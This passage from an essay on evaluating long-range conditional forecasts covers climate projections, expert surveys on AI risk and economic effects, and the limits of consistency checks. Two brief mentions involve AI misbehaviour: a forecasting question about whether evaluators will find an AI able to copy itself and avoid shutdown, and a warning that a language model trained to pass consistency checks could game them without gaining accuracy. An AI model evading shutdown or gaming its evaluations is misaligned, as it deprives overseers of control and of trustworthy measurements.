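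The concerned experts also expected to learn little in the near term. They rated the 2030 questions at 0.63% on average and the later ones at 5.9% (p = .043). Better early questions may exist, because the first selection was unreliable. To save the experts' time, colleagues who knew their views made that selection for them. A question the researchers had drawn at random from the bottom half then ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

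We should expect low values when a near-term event affects the distant outcome only through something in between. Let N be the statement "emissions in 2030 are above today's level". Suppose N has a probability of 0.5 and moves the probability of S from 0.4 to 0.5 if true and to 0.3 if false. If N matters to Y only through S, the probability of Y moves from 0.34 to 0.40 or 0.28. Measured by squared error, N removes about 4% of the uncertainty about S, and S removes 39% of the uncertainty about Y. A swing of 20 percentage points in the forecast for 2050 would look like important news, but the two shares multiply, so N removes only 1.6% of the uncertainty about Y.

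However, answers that each change a forecast only slightly can together change it a lot. In a follow-up, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of answers to four of the best questions. On average, they would multiply their forecast of extinction by 10.7 if all four events happened, and by 0.3 if none did.

The method is also expensive, and language models might make it cheaper. *The promise of conditional forecasting* describes a small contest in 2023 in which people wrote near-term questions meant to help forecast what share of marriages would be same-sex in 2050. Judges who didn't know the source of each question rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than the ones people wrote.

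### Whether near-term answers would settle a disagreement

People who disagree about 2100 often want an earlier event that could show who is right. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people for eight weeks in 2023 to look for one. Half were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and half were experts concerned about AI. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

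One of the best questions they found for 2030 was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. A yes would worry the sceptics, and a no would reassure the concerned group because it would mean several more years of progress without such abilities. For the median pair of opponents, the answer would be expected to narrow the gap by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

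The martingale rule helps to explain why the gap closes so slowly. If two consistent forecasters agree on the probability of the near-term event, they can't expect learning whether it happened to bring them closer. Each one's later forecasts average out to today's, so the difference between them does too. The expected size of the gap therefore can't be smaller than it is now, and it can easily be larger. The second forecaster from the first section also gave S a probability of 0.4, but put Y at 0.3 with or without it. That forecast is only 0.04 away from the implied forecast of 0.34 today, but in 2050 the gap will be 0.4 if S has happened and 0.2 if it hasn't, or 0.28 on average.

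We should expect a near-term question to narrow a disagreement only if the two sides also disagree about how it will turn out. If one person gave S a probability of 0.8 and another 0.1, and both accepted 0.7 and 0.1 for Y with and without S, their forecasts of Y would be 0.58 and 0.16. Learning whether S happened would close the gap. But Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament often agreed about near-term AI developments while disagreeing about extinction. In their own study, the concerned group's median date for AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Events up to 2030 could go roughly as both groups expected, and the groups could still disagree about the rest of the century.

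Another highly informative question for each group was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Using this question resembles scoring a forecast against a later one, and it has the same weakness, because peers may change their minds together for bad reasons.

### Forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

Some recent surveys ask the same people for a direct forecast, forecasts under several scenarios, and the probability of each scenario, which together are enough to check whether the forecasts are consistent. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports such a survey on the American economy in 2030 and 2050. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), the respondents were 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

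The three scenarios describe what AI can do by 2030. AI is a capable assistant if progress is slow, an effective collaborator if it is moderate, and better than humans at most cognitive and physical tasks if it is rapid. Respondents chose the scenario that fitted best overall, so the three cover every possible future, unlike the climate pathways in the first section. The drawback is that "rapid" also has to include progress much faster than the scenario describes.

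Economists put the chance of moderate AI progress at 47% and rapid progress at 14%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's survey summary, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, which leaves 39% for slow progress. InvestmentNews' *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* gives their median forecasts for the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 as 59.2% in the slow scenario, 57.0% in the moderate and 55.0% in the rapid. Weighting these by the scenario probabilities implies a forecast of about 57.6%. A direct forecast below 55.0% or above 59.2% would be hard to reconcile with the scenarios. Since the rate was 62.6% in 2025, a direct forecast consistent with them would show a fall of at least 3.4 percentage points by 2050.

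The median direct forecast for economic growth is 2.5% a year, and the economists' median under rapid progress is 3.5%. If we take 2.5% as the direct forecast for 2050, growth in the other two scenarios would have to average about 2.3%. This is close to the 2.4% recorded for 2025, so the direct and scenario forecasts could easily be consistent.

However, published medians can't show whether individual forecasters are consistent. Suppose three forecasters agree that Y is impossible without S. They put the probability of S at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and the probability of Y given S at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Their direct forecasts of Y are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.09, so all three are consistent. Yet the median direct forecast is 0.09, while multiplying the median for S by the median for Y given S gives 0.25. A proper test would compare each respondent's answers with one another before combining them across respondents.

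The survey also suggests how much learning the answer in 2030 would reduce uncertainty. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that only 5.2% of the variance in forecasts lies between scenarios. In the running example, 39% of the uncertainty lay between S and not-S. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the survey's variance includes disagreement between experts, but knowing which scenario came true would clearly leave most of the spread. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy. If so, near-term questions about how businesses and workers respond to AI may be more informative than questions about its capabilities.

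The Forecasting Research Institute asks similar questions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey. In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gives a 2% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity by 2100 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. The forecasts pass two simple checks. They are higher for later dates, and under rapid progress the 10% forecast for a catastrophe caused by AI is below the 15% forecast for one from any cause.

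Computing an implied forecast would also require scenario probabilities. In the LEAP survey, experts estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. *Introducing LEAP* reports the average answers as a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. But an expert certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would answer 23%, even though they were sure that most would choose something else. Using these answers as probabilities in the law of total probability would therefore be a mistake.

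Some of LEAP's forecasts concern the next few years. The median expert expects Americans to report $25 billion in cybercrime losses in 2026 if AI progress through 2030 is slow, and $31 billion if it is rapid. Nobody will know which of these forecasts to score until 2030, even though the 2026 figure will come out sooner. Until then, the figure is only weak evidence about which scenario is coming.

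### Whether people will update as they said

A forecast conditional on an event in 2030 also predicts what the forecaster will think once the event has happened. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their participants again about extinction by 2100, starting in 2030, when the first questions resolve. The researchers could then compare the new forecasts with the conditional ones. In the running example, if the same check were done in 2050, the first forecaster should be near 0.7 or 0.1, depending on emissions, and the second should still be at 0.3.

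A mismatch in one person's forecasts would prove little, because they will have learned many other things by then. Forecasts can also change before any of the nearer-term questions are resolved. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of the seven superforecasters in the follow-up roughly quadrupled their forecasts of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that recent events or thinking through the scenarios may have caused the change. By comparison, the middle half of the superforecasters' answers for 2030 events ranged from no change to a 50% increase. To detect updates of that size, researchers would need many more people, and should compare those who expected to update with those who didn't.

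Forecasting platforms could supply the numbers. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast the extinction question, four of the most informative indicators, and four conditional pairs that link the indicators to extinction. When an indicator resolves, anyone can compare the community's new extinction forecast with its earlier conditional one. Points are a poor incentive here, though, because a forecaster who correctly predicted extinction could never receive them. LEAP is better placed to follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP has for the first time repeated a question from its first wave, about AI's effect on society by 2040.

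A forecaster who updates exactly as promised may still be wrong to do so. The forecaster who goes from 0.34 to 0.7 after emissions rise may be overestimating how strongly the climate responds. Testing whether such updates are accurate requires subjects where the final outcome also arrives soon. FRI has run a conditional trees experiment on one such subject, baseball games.

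## The view that only the response to a scenario should be scored

Climate scientists have published temperature projections since the early 1970s, so they can compare the older ones with the warming that followed. Many of them think the comparison should exclude errors in the assumed emissions, because emissions depend on politics, technology and economic growth. Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, write that climate modellers "cannot be expected to accurately project future emissions". They would judge a model by how much warming it projects for a given change in its inputs.

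In the running example, a forecaster who takes this view gives Y (warming above 3°C by 2100) a probability of 0.7 if S (emissions in 2050 above today's level) happens and 0.1 if it doesn't. The forecaster declines to give S a probability and so makes no claim about how likely Y is overall.

### How modellers build scenarios

The newest scenarios for climate models come from ScenarioMIP, a project within the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), through which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments. Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe seven scenarios in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. There are so few because the largest climate models take a lot of computing time to run.

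| Scenario | Emissions this century |
|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with countries rolling back climate policy |
| High-to-Low | Close to High until the second half of the century, then falling to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Medium | What follows from freezing policies as of 2025 |
| Medium-to-Low | The same as Medium until 2040, then falling to net zero CO2 by 2100 |
| Low | Low enough that warming is likely to stay below 2°C |
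| Low-to-Negative | Low enough to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 after a large overshoot |
| Very Low | Low enough to bring warming back to 1.5°C by 2100 with as little overshoot as plausible |

The designers begin with short descriptions like these. Teams then use integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy and land use together, to work out matching emissions. Different futures can fit the same description. The teams found that a future of rapid growth and one of nationalism and trade barriers could both fit the High scenario, with fairly similar emissions. The project picks one version of each scenario as the "marker" and aligns it with historical emissions up to 2023. Climate models then calculate the warming. Preliminary estimates for 2100 range from about 1.5°C to almost 3.5°C.

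The scenarios leave out the damage that climate change would do to farming, economic growth and ecosystems, because other researchers will use the results to estimate that damage and would otherwise count it twice. The High scenario therefore combines severe warming with an economy that the warming doesn't affect. A world exactly like that can't occur, so any probability given to the scenario would have to refer to a range of emissions around its path.

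### The dispute over probabilities

The dispute began with an earlier set of scenarios, the 40 in the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (2000), which were produced with six models. *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) recounts that the team that wrote the report thought it impossible to say how likely any of the scenarios was. The report gives one reason, which is that the uncertainty due to whatever the modellers have left out through ignorance is unquantifiable in principle.

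Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, published in *Nature*, that to combat global warming, the world must first assess how likely it is. Two months later, in the same journal, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001) called in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* for research on all the potential outcomes instead of attempts to "guess which is likeliest to occur". Grubler and Nakicenovic had both worked on the IPCC scenarios.

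Supporters of probabilities argue that people can't decide well without them. A city can't afford to prepare equally for 1.5°C and 3.5°C of warming, so it has to judge which is more likely. Lempert and colleagues, who oppose consensus probabilities for emissions, report another of their opponents' arguments, that if experts won't estimate the probabilities, decision-makers will make their own politically motivated estimates.

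Lempert and colleagues reply that climate policy involves "deep uncertainty", meaning that people don't know or can't agree on the right model, the probabilities of its inputs, or how to value the results. They expect decision-makers to trust whichever expert probabilities suit their values and priorities. They also worry that people treat any published distribution as a fact about the world, when it may only summarise one group's assumptions.

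Dessai and Hulme (2004), in *Does climate adaptation policy need probabilities?*, raise the problem that people act on what they learn, which makes their behaviour largely impossible to predict. For example, a forecast of high emissions might lead governments to cut them. This makes forecasting harder, but a correct forecast may still exist. Suppose that publishing a probability p for S changes the true probability to 0.6 − 0.5p. Publishing 0.6 would then lower the true probability to 0.3, but publishing 0.4 would make it 0.4, so that forecast would be correct. To find this forecast, the forecaster has to know how strongly governments would react, and there is little evidence about that.

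Van Vuuren and colleagues give a more modest reason for omitting probabilities from the new set. They say that estimating them requires choices of method and subjective judgments that few people in the field share. Yet they still make some judgments about likelihood. They call a scenario plausible if its likelihood is "non-negligible", and they expect people to consider the highest and lowest scenarios less likely than those in between. But they decline to give the numbers that a consistency check needs.

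### What planners and forecasters lose without a probability

Planners can often manage without an exact probability. Suppose a sea defence costs €30 million and would prevent €100 million of damage if Y happens. It is worth building if P(Y) is above 0.3. With the running example's conditional forecasts,

P(Y) = 0.1 + 0.6 × P(S),

so the planners only have to decide whether S has more than a one-in-three chance. Lempert and colleagues recommend this order of work. They start with a policy that does reasonably well in many futures, find the futures in which it fails, and calculate how likely those would have to be before another policy became better. *Using more realistic scenarios and assigning probabilities is not a robust basis* (2020), a letter to *Nature*, recommends a similar approach: take early steps that are useful in many scenarios and leave room to change course later.

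But someone who wants to evaluate a forecaster loses more. If the forecaster withholds P(S), the evaluator can't calculate an implied forecast and can only check that the direct forecast of 0.5 lies between the two conditional ones. That check doesn't detect the discrepancy of 0.16.

Even a rough bound on the probability of S would restore part of the check. Anyone who agrees that S is no more likely than not must accept an implied forecast of at most 0.4, which rules out a direct forecast of 0.5. The scenario makers could therefore make some useful checks possible by publishing wide ranges, without agreeing on a single distribution.

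### Scoring a projection from 1988

In 1988, James Hansen and colleagues at NASA published projections that received wide attention when he testified to the US Congress. They ran one climate model with three scenarios: A, with very high emissions; B, which they described as "perhaps the most plausible of the three"; and C, in which emissions fell drastically. Hausfather and colleagues checked the projections against temperatures up to 2017.

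The first step is to compare the temperatures directly. Scenario B gave about 54% more warming than occurred, which suggests that the model was much too sensitive.

The next step is to compare the inputs. Human-caused radiative forcing in Scenario B grew 27% faster than the best estimate of the actual growth. Its carbon dioxide concentrations were close to the real ones, but Hansen and colleagues had assumed too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial gases that includes refrigerants.

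Finally, Hausfather and colleagues calculate the warming per unit of forcing and express it as

implied TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF.

TCR is the transient climate response, roughly the warming reached when a steady rise in carbon dioxide has doubled its concentration. F₂ₓ is the forcing from that doubling, which they set at 3.7 watts per square metre. ΔT/ΔF is the slope of a line fitted to temperature against human-caused forcing. They calculate this slope once for the model and once for the observations.

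For Scenario B, dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.21, so the model warmed about 21% too much for a given forcing. If the real climate warmed by 0.5°C per watt per square metre, for example, its implied TCR would be 1.85°C and the model's about 2.24°C. Correcting for the forcing reduces the error from 54% to about 21%, so more than half of the original error came from the inputs.

Hausfather and colleagues then tested whether the remaining gap was larger than the uncertainty in the observations. They combined five temperature records with 1,000 estimates of past forcing, and called a projection consistent with the observations if the 95% interval for the difference included zero, as it did for Scenario B.

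They also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the projection did no better than assuming no change.

| Scenario | Growth in forcing | Skill on temperature | Skill on warming per unit of forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% faster than in reality | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% faster than in reality | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Almost none after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario C has the best score for temperature and the worst for the response, although the same model produced all three scenarios. Oceans warm slowly, so temperatures keep rising for a while after forcing levels off, which raises the ratio of warming to forcing. Hausfather and colleagues treat C's low score as a limitation of the formula, which assumes warming is proportional to forcing. This is reasonable, but it means the correction works only when the real forcing path is fairly similar to the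 assumed one.

### Seventeen old projections

Hausfather and colleagues applied both tests to 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001. Ten matched the observed warming, four overestimated it and three underestimated it. After the researchers accounted for the forcing that had actually occurred, 14 matched.

The correction raised the number of projections that matched the observations from ten to 14, but the average skill was 0.69 on both tests. Eight projections scored higher on the response than on temperature, eight scored lower, and one stayed the same. The correction also exposed some projections that had been right by luck. Several early models left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcing too low. They also ignored the time oceans take to warm, which made their response too high. These errors partly cancelled, so the temperatures came out about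 right. One projection from 1970 fell from a skill of 0.91 on temperature to 0.41 on the response, and no longer matched the observations.

"Consistent" is also a weak standard when the uncertainty is large. Another projection from 1970 passed the response test, but the range for its skill was −0.11 to 0.94, so it may have been anywhere from worse than assuming no change to almost perfect. The 17 projections also aren't independent, since three are Hansen's scenarios from 1988. Together they are good evidence that climate models got the size of the response roughly right, but much weaker evidence about which model was best.

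The result also depends on what counts as an input. Most of the projections overestimated carbon dioxide concentrations, some by as much as 40 parts per million. A modeller could have done so by overestimating emissions or by underestimating how much carbon the oceans and forests would absorb. The second mistake is about a natural process, but the correction takes forcing as given, so neither mistake affects the score.

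The new scenarios should make this less of a problem. In earlier rounds, ScenarioMIP gave the models carbon dioxide concentrations. It now asks most of them to calculate concentrations from emissions. A future evaluation could then give these models the actual emissions and include their carbon-cycle errors in the score.

### The same method for technology costs

Forecasters of technology costs can separate a scenario from the response to it in much the same way. An experience curve relates the cost of a technology to the total amount that people have ever produced or installed:

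cost = starting cost × (total now / total at the start)^(−b).

Each doubling of total deployment reduces the cost by the same percentage, which is 20% if the curve's exponent b is 0.322. The curve gives a cost for any amount of deployment but doesn't predict how much deployment there will be, just as a climate model gives warming for any emissions path.

Suppose a forecaster uses this curve for solar panels that cost €1.00 per watt and expects total installations to grow fourfold in six years. That is two doublings, so the forecast cost is €1.00 × 0.8² = €0.64. Installations instead grow sixteenfold and the cost falls to €0.45, which makes the forecast 42% too high. With the actual four doublings, the curve gives €1.00 × 0.8⁴ = €0.41, which is only 9% too low. The forecaster misjudged how many panels people would buy but was nearly right about how installations would affect cost.

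This correction is less trustworthy than the one for climate models, because cost also affects deployment. If an unexpected improvement in manufacturing makes panels cheaper, people buy more of them. The lower cost then seems to result from the extra purchases, and the forecaster gets too much credit for the curve. Warming also affects emissions, but probably much less over a few decades.

It can also be hard to tell whether costs fall because of deployment or simply over time. If installations double every three years, a 20% fall per doubling is equivalent to a fall of about 7% a year. The two rules give different forecasts only when deployment speeds up or slows down. In the example, the rule based on time would still have given €0.64, so the actual cost of €0.45 favours the experience curve, though an unexpected improvement in manufacturing could also explain it.

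### Attempts to supply the missing probabilities

Some researchers have tried to estimate how likely different emissions paths are. Van Vuuren and colleagues cite Liu and Raftery (2021), Moore and colleagues (2022), and Rennert and colleagues (2022), who worked with the research institute Resources for the Future. In a slide presentation, Van Vuuren and Riahi contrast the probabilistic method with storylines. Modellers who use storylines choose a few consistent sets of assumptions. Those who use the probabilistic method make a best guess and estimate a range for every important input, such as population or economic growth, and from these obtain a best guess and a range for emissions.

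They can do this by drawing the inputs at random and running the model thousands of times. If emissions in 2050 are above today's level in 4,000 of 10,000 runs, the model gives S a probability of 0.4, and the implied forecast of Y is again 0.34. The model's emissions forecasts for earlier years could be scored much sooner than its forecast for 2050.

But the inputs have to rest on the same assumptions as the conditional forecasts. Suppose the runs include no new climate policies, and S happens in 60% of them. Putting 0.6 into the equation gives 0.46, which may be a good forecast of Y without new policies but isn't an overall forecast of Y. A forecaster who expects new policies could give a lower number without being inconsistent.

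Lempert and colleagues doubt that such distributions are a sound basis for policy. The causes of emissions affect one another and can change over time, and they think the 21st century may differ from the 20th as much as the 20th did from the 19th. This is a good reason to make the distribution wide, but a less convincing reason to have none, because a wide distribution can still rule out some direct forecasts.

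*Estimating the likelihood of GHG concentration scenarios* estimates how likely the existing scenarios are relative to one another. It compares emissions in five sets of probabilistic simulations, from four integrated assessment models, with the emissions that climate models associate with each scenario. The results suggest that SSP5-8.5, the highest scenario in the previous CMIP round, is unlikely after mid-century.

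### The end of the highest scenario

The 8.5 in SSP5-8.5 and its predecessor, RCP8.5, refers to a forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100. Critics have questioned for years whether emissions could get high enough to cause that much forcing. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call those emissions implausible because renewable energy has become cheaper, countries have introduced climate policies, and recent emissions have been lower than the scenario assumed. The top of the new scenario range is therefore lower. The bottom is higher because many older low scenarios no longer fit the emissions of the 2020s. Even the lowest new scenario is expected to pass 1.5°C for a time.

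Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026), in *On the death of RCP8.5*, report that the US president reacted by calling the projections "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" This confuses a projection with a forecast, since lower emissions don't show that the models were wrong about the effect of very high ones. Still, the confusion supports Schneider's side of the dispute, because readers may supply their own probability when scientists publish a scenario without one. A reader who assumes the highest scenario is the expected one will be badly misled.

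The choice of reference scenario can also change how much progress the world seems to have made. In an essay republished by Skeptical Science, Hausfather, Peters and Forster estimate that policy and technology have reduced expected warming in 2100 by about 0.7°C from their preferred baseline of about 3.5°C, the average of many scenarios without strong climate policy. Measured from RCP8.5, the reduction would be 1.7°C. The average is a more reasonable baseline than the most extreme scenario, but it gives each published scenario equal weight, so it still relies on an implicit judgment about probability.

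IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, an explainer from the consortium of integrated assessment modellers, says that with the highest scenario removed, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 because the climate may respond more strongly than expected. In the running example, the news about emissions is a reason to lower P(S) but not the 0.7.

### Where there is nothing to score

If a scenario doesn't happen, a single probability conditional on it can't be scored. Hansen's Scenario A never happened, but Hausfather and colleagues could still test his model because it links warming to forcing. A forecaster who gives only the probabilities 0.7 and 0.1 provides no such relationship to test. Asking forecasters for expected warming at several levels of emissions would help, because someone could later compare their answers with the outcome at whatever level occurred.

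Even then, scoring the response is slow. Hausfather and colleagues left a projection from 2007 out of their main analysis because ten years of temperatures were too few to separate the warming trend from natural variation. By the time a model has a track record, scientists have usually replaced it. The older model's success is a reason to trust the methods scientists use, but their newest models may differ in ways that no past outcome has tested.

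Scoring only the response also leaves the emissions forecast unchecked. In the running example, S accounts for 39% of the uncertainty about Y, measured by squared error. Someone could have an excellent record on how the climate responds and still give poor forecasts for 2100 because they misjudge what governments will do.

Responses unlike anything in the record are the hardest to check. The formula for warming per unit of forcing works when forcing rises steadily, but it gave a misleading result for Scenario C, in which forcing only levelled off. In several of the new scenarios, greenhouse gas concentrations peak and then fall, and the High scenario is partly meant to explore possible tipping points, where a part of the climate system changes abruptly. Present-day measurements may narrow some of these projections, but a model that correctly projected the warming from 1988 to 2017 could still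 be wrong about how quickly the world would cool after an overshoot, or about the temperature at which an ice sheet starts to collapse.

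## The view that the distant forecast remains untested

Some physicists, statisticians and philosophers of science doubt that checks like these can test a forecast for 2100. A forecaster can be consistent, do well on questions about 2050 and describe the climate's past behaviour correctly, yet still be badly wrong about 2100. Some researchers conclude that governments should stop trying to pick the right forecast and instead look for policies that don't depend on having one.

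### Consistent forecasts of the wrong world

Someone who answers 0.5 to all four questions in the running example passes the consistency check without knowing anything about the subject. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything would also pass several of their ten checks for language models, including the law of total probability and the rule that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. By the formulas they list, this strategy passes seven of the ten. It fails the other three because they multiply or add probabilities. For example, if S (higher emissions in 2050) has a probability of 0.5, and Y (warming above 3°C by 2100) has a probability of 0.5 given S, the probability of both is 0.25, but this forecaster answers 0.5.

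The forecaster could pass all ten with a small change, by treating unrelated statements as tosses of separate fair coins. They would then give a probability of 0.25 to two such statements both coming true and 0.75 to at least one coming true. This requires some logic but no knowledge of emissions or the climate.

A forecaster could also pass some tests by forecasting the wrong thing well. Patton and Timmermann (2011), in *Forecast Rationality Tests Based on Multi-Horizon Bounds*, propose some tests of economic forecasts that don't require data on what happened. They concede that someone could pass these tests by generating an artificial series of numbers unrelated to the economy, forecasting it as well as possible, and presenting the results as economic forecasts.

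A program can also be skilled without being perfectly consistent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays chess far better than humans. If a position has no pawns and castling is impossible, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change who should win. Yet in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions, rotation or reflection changed the program's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. At least one of the conflicting evaluations must be wrong, though two matching evaluations may both be wrong.

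Paleka and colleagues reply that it should be difficult to pass many different checks without a consistent model of the world. This is plausible for forecasters who are trying to answer well, because giving varied answers to hundreds of linked questions without contradiction requires keeping track of how the events are connected. It's less plausible for a language model trained to pass the checks, and Paleka and colleagues warn that such a model could become more consistent without becoming more accurate. They suggest having an adversary choose checks that the model will probably fail. This would make the checks harder to game, but a forecaster with a consistent but false model of the world could still pass them.

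### Two forecasters whom 2050 can't separate

Near-term outcomes do check a forecast against real events, but they may not test the part that matters. We can compare two forecasters, A and B, where A accepts the scenario and conditional forecasts in the running example.

| Forecast | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Y given S | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Y given not-S | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Y, implied | 0.34 | 0.092 |

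In 2050, A and B will get equal Brier scores, whatever has happened to emissions. An evaluator who started with even odds on which forecaster had the better model will have no reason to change them, because A and B gave the outcome the same probability. More near-term questions won't help if A and B agree on those as well. Their scores could show that both are excellent at forecasting emissions, but not whether the chance of passing 3°C in a high-emissions world is 0.7 or 0.2.

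Even the outcome in 2100 may do little to distinguish A from B. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator should multiply the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that A and B gave to what happened. The odds become 3.5 to 1 in favour of A if S and Y both happen, and about 2.7 to 1 in favour of B if S happens without Y. If neither happens, which both forecasters consider the most likely result, the odds barely change.

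Scenario models have the same problem. Howerton and Lessler (2025) give the example of projecting hospital admissions for low and high vaccination rates in *Assessing model error in counterfactual worlds*. The actual rate will probably match neither scenario. Two models can have the same error at the actual rate but very different errors in the scenarios that decision-makers asked about. Errors can also cancel out. A model that projects too many admissions at a high vaccination rate may look accurate if fewer people get vaccinated than the scenario assumed, because the lower rate increases actual admissions.

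Howerton and Lessler describe three ways to estimate the missing errors:

- Score only the scenarios that came close to reality. This says little about the others, and there may be no close ones.
- Rerun each model with the actual vaccination rates of many places, such as the American states, and see how its error varies with the rate. The modellers must not use anything they have learned since the original projections.
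- Use the differences between places to estimate how many admissions each scenario would have led to, and compare the projections with these estimates.

They prefer the third method when a good statistical model of the outcomes is available. This method requires the evaluator to account for other differences between places with high and low vaccination rates. Technology forecasters can sometimes use similar comparisons, because countries adopt technologies such as solar panels at different speeds. But there is only one global climate, so tests of A and B must rely on past periods or intermediate dates.

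Suppose S has happened, and that A had given a 0.9 chance of warming passing 2°C by 2060 if S happened, while B had given 0.6. If warming is still below 2°C in 2060, the evaluator should multiply the odds by four in B's favour. If it has passed 2°C, they should multiply the odds by 1.5 in A's favour. The evaluator can therefore test the link between emissions and warming decades before 2100, provided that the reason for the disagreement already affects the forecasts for 2060. It will if B thinks the climate responds weakly to greenhouse gases. But if B expects governments to remove huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air in the 2080s, the two may agree about 2060, and the evaluator will learn nothing from the result about who is right. An evaluator should find out why forecasters disagree before choosing the intermediate questions.

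### Links that may not last

A link that held in the past may fail later because of a new policy, a new technology or a change in the climate system. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, argue that this makes climate prediction very different from weather forecasting. Weather forecasters have an archive of forecasts and outcomes that grows every day, whereas climate modellers predict conditions that nobody has observed. Modellers can't use past climate data as an independent test either, because the data guided the models' development.

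Stainforth and colleagues conclude that even a system known to be reliable for the 20th century could not be shown to be reliable for the 21st. They compare this to visiting South Africa after living only in Spain. The visitor might expect different speed limits, but not that people drive on the left.

Many researchers assume that models which reproduce the past climate well will also project the future well, according to *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017). The philosopher Wendy Parker disagrees. Otto, Ferro and colleagues (2015) summarise her reasons in *On judging the credibility of climate predictions*: modellers may have tuned their models to fit the past, and future greenhouse gas concentrations will be very different from those of the past.

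Otto and colleagues add that a model may be adequate for one type of prediction but not another. A model good enough for global temperature may therefore be useless for regional rainfall. Stainforth and colleagues compared 408 versions of one climate model and found that doubling carbon dioxide changed winter rainfall around the Mediterranean by between −28% and +20%. They think the true uncertainty is at least this large, because modellers have explored only some of the possible models.

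A model can also do well in near-term tests and fail soon afterwards. Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, imagine a pond in which r is the number of fish as a share of the maximum. A forecaster predicts next week's value with the formula

4r(1 − r),

but the true value is

0.9 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.1 × (16/5) × r(1 − 2r² + r³).

The two formulas never differ by more than about 0.005 over one week. Frigg and colleagues ran both from the same 1,024 similar starting values to represent uncertainty about the initial number of fish. The resulting distributions overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. When the researchers repeated this with 2,048 different starting distributions, the forecaster's probabilities after eight weeks were close to the true ones in only about a quarter of cases.

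However, the pond is a chaotic system, and the forecaster is predicting its state in a particular week. Y depends on global average temperature, which should be less sensitive to small errors of this kind. Even in the pond, the two distributions looked similar again after 16 and 32 weeks, as both settled into a long-run pattern. Frigg and colleagues say that this won't happen for every model, but acknowledge that parts of their general argument rest on plausibility rather than proof. The example shows that good short-range forecasts don't guarantee good longer-range ones, but it doesn't show that projections of global warming fail in this way.

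The best reply to the argument from changing links is that physical links are more stable than social ones. Stainforth and colleagues themselves have more confidence in projections of global average temperature, because simpler models based on the Earth's energy balance give consistent results. They also trust relationships more when scientists understand the physical cause. Carbon dioxide will trap heat in 2090 for the same reason it does now, but no similar law determines how governments will respond to high emissions. Physical links could still change if warming pushes part of the climate system past a tipping point.

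A's conditional forecast of 0.7 depends on both kinds of link, because it covers policy and technology after 2050 as well as the climate's response. Suppose A based this forecast on past experience but now sees a 20% chance of a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which would lower the probability to 0.2. The conditional forecast becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. If the forecast for not-S stays at 0.1, the implied forecast falls from 0.34 to 0.30. Forecasters can allow for a broken link this way, but past experience offers little help in choosing the 20%.

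Otto and colleagues propose a more limited use of past results. If a new forecast is harder than a group of earlier ones, the earlier results set an upper limit on its expected accuracy. For example, if 90% of the earlier forecasts were within 0.1°C, the new one should have less than a 90% chance of being that close. Judging which forecasts are harder is difficult. In tests with a British climate model, Otto and colleagues correctly expected larger errors ten years ahead than one year ahead. They also expected the model to predict real temperatures less accurately than those simulated by a French model, but it predicted the real ones more accurately.

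Past forecasts are mostly easier than forecasts for 2100, so they are more useful for detecting bad models than for confirming good ones. *Towards a definition of climate science* similarly argues that a model that fails a test against past data doesn't work properly, but that passing doesn't guarantee good projections.

### Policies that don't need the right forecast

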